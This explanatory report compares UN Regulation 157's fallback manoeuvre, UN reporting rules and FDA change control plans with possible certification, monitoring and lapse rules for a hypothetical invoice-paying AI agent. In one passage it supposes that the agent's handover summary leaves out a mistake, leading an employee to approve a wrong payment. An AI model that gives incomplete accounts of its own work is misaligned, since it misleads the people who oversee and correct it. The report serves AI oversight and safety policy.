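UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, sets out the steps of an unusually precise fallback called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

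1. The system recognises that it can't continue, because of a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one such as roadworks, or a failure.
2. It asks the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also suspends any film or game on the car's displays, and keeps driving in the meantime.
3. If the driver doesn't respond, it strengthens the warning within 4 seconds.
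4. No earlier than 10 seconds after the request, it starts the manoeuvre. After a severe failure it may start at once.
5. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It aims for the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, or else stops in its lane.
6. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The driver can't reactivate it without restarting the engine.

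At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m in the 10 seconds before the manoeuvre and 163 m while braking, or 524 m in total. The minimum detection range at that speed is only 150 m. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the system must ask the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop in time, so it needs the exit's location long before its sensors can detect it. Roadworks that come into view at 150 m are about four seconds away, so the car would have to brake for them before the manoeuvre could begin.

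The system must also check that the driver can take over. It treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected two signs of availability, such as blinking and head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It may then warn the driver for up to 15 seconds before asking them to take over. If a driver fell asleep just after the last sign, 55 seconds could pass before the manoeuvre began, and the car would travel about 2 km at 130 km/h. This delay is acceptable if the system is working normally, but dangerous if its performance is falling without the system detecting it.

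The 2026 UN rules call the safe state a "mitigated risk condition", and governments are still discussing how a car should reach it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed that the system cancel a handover if the person taking over isn't suitably engaged in time. Under their proposal, the system would also reduce its control gradually and could increase it again if the car responded unsafely. The United Kingdom has pointed out that the rules lack provisions for reactivating a system after someone clears a fault.

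### Abstention and handover by an agent

An AI agent could follow similar steps. The right-hand column is one possible design for the invoice agent.

| Step | Car under Regulation 157 | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A failure, or conditions the system can't handle | Low confidence, a tool fault or an alarm from the monitor |
| Request | Signals to the driver | A message to a named employee, with the reason and the relevant documents |
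| While waiting | Keeps driving | Holds the payment and continues with other invoices |
| No response | Stops the car | Leaves the invoice unpaid and alerts a second employee |
| Restart | Needs a new engine start | Needs an employee to confirm the repair |

Stopping is harder to define for an agent. If an agent stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, the supplier may get paid twice, so the agent has to complete or reverse the current step before it stops. In some jobs, doing nothing is also dangerous. An agent that sorts emergency calls has to pass any call it abstains on to someone who will answer it.

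Handing over also takes longer with an agent than with a car. A driver can look up and see the road, but an employee may need several minutes to understand what an agent has done in 60 tool calls. If the agent's summary leaves out a mistake, the employee could approve the wrong payment.

An agent that has degraded may not detect that it needs its fallback. Pan and colleagues recommend checking every action with external effects in separate software that the agent can't switch off. Depending on the risk, the software might record more detail, pause the agent, require a person's confirmation, block the action or isolate the whole system. These checks work well for actions that a fixed rule can forbid, such as paying an unknown account. They're less useful for catching a payment of a plausible but wrong amount to the right supplier.

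### Why the fallback needs its own minimum

A fallback can also fail. Suppose a robotaxi needs its fallback once in 1,000 hours, 1% of fallback manoeuvres end in a serious crash, and one in 20 of those crashes is fatal. That is one death in 2 million hours, five times the EU's indicative limit of one in 10 million. Even if normal driving caused no deaths, staying within that limit would require that no more than 0.2% of fallback manoeuvres end in a serious crash. Showing this under the zero-failure rule would take 1,497 independent manoeuvres without a serious crash.

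The steps in Regulation 157 fix times and a braking rate, but they don't set a minimum share of fallback manoeuvres that must end safely or limit how often a system may need one. If degradation made the robotaxi need its fallback ten times as often, failed manoeuvres would cause ten times as many deaths, even at the same failure rate. A requirement therefore has to cover how often the fallback is needed as well as how often it fails.

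The test should also include the problems that trigger the fallback. A dirty camera could both cause the car to stop and prevent it from finding the hard shoulder, so tests with a clean camera would make the manoeuvre look more reliable than it is.

When people are the fallback, their capacity matters. An agent that processes 1,000 invoices a day and hands over 5% of them gives a clerk 50 to check. If a new invoice format makes the agent less reliable and raises the share to 15%, the clerk has 150. A clerk who can check only 60 properly will have to rush or leave 90 waiting.

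In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. GlobalAutoRegs lists two later proposals on such problems. The United Kingdom has raised possible requirements for what a vehicle must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive, and the European Commission has proposed emergency recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet.

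### Reporting under the UN driving rules

UN News (2026) reports that the 2026 UN rules require makers to continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on real roads. According to Sidley's commentary on the draft, makers must also investigate safety-relevant events and use the findings to update their hazard analysis. They must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving.

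Without a precise definition of those occurrences, one maker might report a near miss that another ignores. Draft guidance from May 2026 included reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In October, though, the United Kingdom called the rules' definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent. The Commission proposed setting objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence and explicitly linking findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. That proposal suggests that the rules don't yet make clear when a vehicle should lose its approval for poor performance.

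Regulation 157 takes a more direct approach, requiring that a system be impossible to activate when it can no longer meet the requirements. This works only for faults that the car's own checks detect, such as a broken radar. Reports from other cars could reveal a fault that those checks miss. An April 2026 proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would require makers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. The authority would then have to upload the information to a secure database within 14 days.

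Serious crashes are too rare to give early warning in a small fleet. The Commission is therefore also studying leading indicators, measurements that may worsen before crashes become more common. It presented a test of several indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of everyday driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832.

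With a score of 0.883, a threshold that caught 80% of crashes might also flag about 20% of normal driving, which is far too many false alarms for judging a single trip. But a fleet's average could still reveal a slow decline. For example, an authority could see that cars were taking longer to restore a safe gap after another vehicle cut in. Regulation 157's distance rule doesn't limit how long that takes.

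### Changes that the regulator approves in advance

A maker may need to change a model to keep it above the minimum, but getting a full new approval for each change could take too long. In 2022, the US Congress authorised predetermined change control plans for medical devices. Under these plans, a maker agrees certain future changes with the FDA and can then make them without a new submission.

FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, asks for a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a retinal screening system might plan to retrain its model for a new camera. The protocol could require the lower 95% confidence bound on sensitivity to exceed 85% on new images from that camera. The maker couldn't use the plan to release a version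 that missed this limit, and would need a new submission for a version that detected a different disease.

Such a protocol also has to limit the number of attempts. If a maker tests ten versions that each fall just short of the minimum, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

FDA has been less specific about measuring performance in real use. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on which metrics and data to use, how to detect a decline, and what should trigger a response. It said the request did not set out proposed or final regulatory expectations. A change control plan covers how a maker may release a new version, but it doesn't necessarily specify how far performance may fall before the maker has to act.

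### When should a change trigger a retest?

Pan and colleagues' rule requires retesting the affected parts after a change, but someone still has to decide which parts are affected. A regulator could use a scheme like this for agents.

| Change | Possible effect | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, retraining or compression | Any answer could change | The full certification test |
| New prompt or policy | The agent may interpret tasks or limits differently | All types of task, including forbidden actions |
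| New memory software or settings | Stored facts may disappear or become harder to find | Long-run tests before and after a reset |
| New tool or permission | The agent can take new actions | Tasks that use the tool, with and without faults |
| New users, longer tasks or different inputs | The system leaves its operating envelope | A new sample from those conditions |
| Ordinary additions to memory | Performance may decline gradually | None within the certified reset interval |

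Even upgrading to a better model is risky, since replacing a model with a newer version made a memory system in AgingBench lose far more facts. If another company hosts the model, the operator may not know it has changed. Regulation 157 uses a software identification number to record which approved software a car has. An agent's certificate could similarly list the exact versions of its model, prompt, memory software and tools.

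The operator should compare each new version with the certified one, as well as with the version just before it. Ten updates that each lower accuracy by half a percentage point lower it by five points in total, but a test of any single update could easily miss the drop.

Performance can decline even when the system hasn't changed, so the certificate also needs a lapse rule that doesn't depend on updates. For the invoice agent, the rule could have these terms.

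- An alarm from the monitor suspends the certificate, and an employee must approve every payment.
- The certificate lapses if the agent fails a retest on new tasks, or if nobody completes one within 30 days.
- The certificate also lapses if the operator stops checking a random sample of invoices, because a decline could then go undetected.
- The certificate expires after a year in any case.

The time limits are examples. A shorter expiry date would make sense where inputs change quickly or correct answers arrive late.

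### Turning failure counts into rates

After retraining a model or changing its software, an operator will want to know whether the repair helped. Pan and colleagues looked for this kind of improvement, reliability growth, in the 479 California disengagements of 2017 to 2019. They combined each company's monthly count with its mileage in this model:

expected disengagements = miles × exp(α + βt)

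Here t is the number of months, α sets the company's starting rate, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. A negative β means disengagements became less frequent per mile. The intervals in the table follow from Pan and colleagues' standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
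| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements in fewer than 100,000 miles.

The simplest analysis assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Under this assumption, the estimate of β was −0.021, a fall of 2.1% a month, which would have reduced Waymo's rate by almost 40% over the two years. The standard error was 0.011, so the estimate was 1.9 standard errors below zero, just enough to count as an improvement in a one-sided test at 95% confidence.

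But Waymo's monthly counts varied more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. Their variance was 2.03 times what the Poisson distribution predicts. In a month with ten expected disengagements, the typical deviation would be about 4.5 instead of 3.2. Changes in routes or in the mix of cars could cause this. To allow for it, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it to 0.016. The estimate was then only 1.3 standard errors below zero, so the apparent improvement could easily have been chance. The evidence was borderline even before the correction, and the corrected result doesn't prove that Waymo's cars stayed the same.

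The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear after the same correction. But even these may be due to easier routes, or to safety drivers becoming slower to take over. The data also leave out dangerous manoeuvres in which nobody takes over. Cars without a safety driver need a different measure.

For a certificate, the level of the failure rate matters more than its trend. If a regulator had allowed at most 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles over the whole period, only Waymo would have passed, with an upper 95% bound of about 0.096. Pony AI improved fastest, but its rate was 2.7 times Waymo's. The limit would also have to specify the roads, because companies could otherwise meet it by driving on easier ones.

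For agents, task-hours or tool calls could replace miles. Pan and colleagues note that public registries of agent incidents record failures but not how much the agents were used, so outsiders can't use them to calculate how often agents fail.
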